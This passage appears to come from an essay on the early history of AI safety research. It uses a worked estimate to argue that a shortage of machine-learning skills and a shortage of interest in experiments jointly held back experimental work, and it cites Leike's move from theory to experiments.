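A rough calculation shows why it is hard to divide the blame between missing skills and missing interest. Suppose the field had 40 researchers in 2013, that 10 per cent of them could run machine learning experiments, and that 10 per cent thought such experiments worth running. If the two traits were independent, the expected number of researchers with both would be 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4, so probably nobody had both. Training all 40 would have produced four experimenters, as would persuading all 40 that experiments were worthwhile without training anyone. Doing both would have produced 40. Either lack could therefore look like the whole explanation to someone who took the other for granted.

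Valuing experiments and knowing how to run them were probably not independent. People who think experiments are worthwhile tend to learn how to run them, and people who have learned how tend to see more uses for them. The missing pipeline caused nearly all of the delay in this example if training alone would have changed the researchers' minds, but much less if they would have gone on proving theorems after the training. Leike, who went from a theoretical thesis to two of the first experimental papers in about a year, is the best-documented person to have faced something like this choice.
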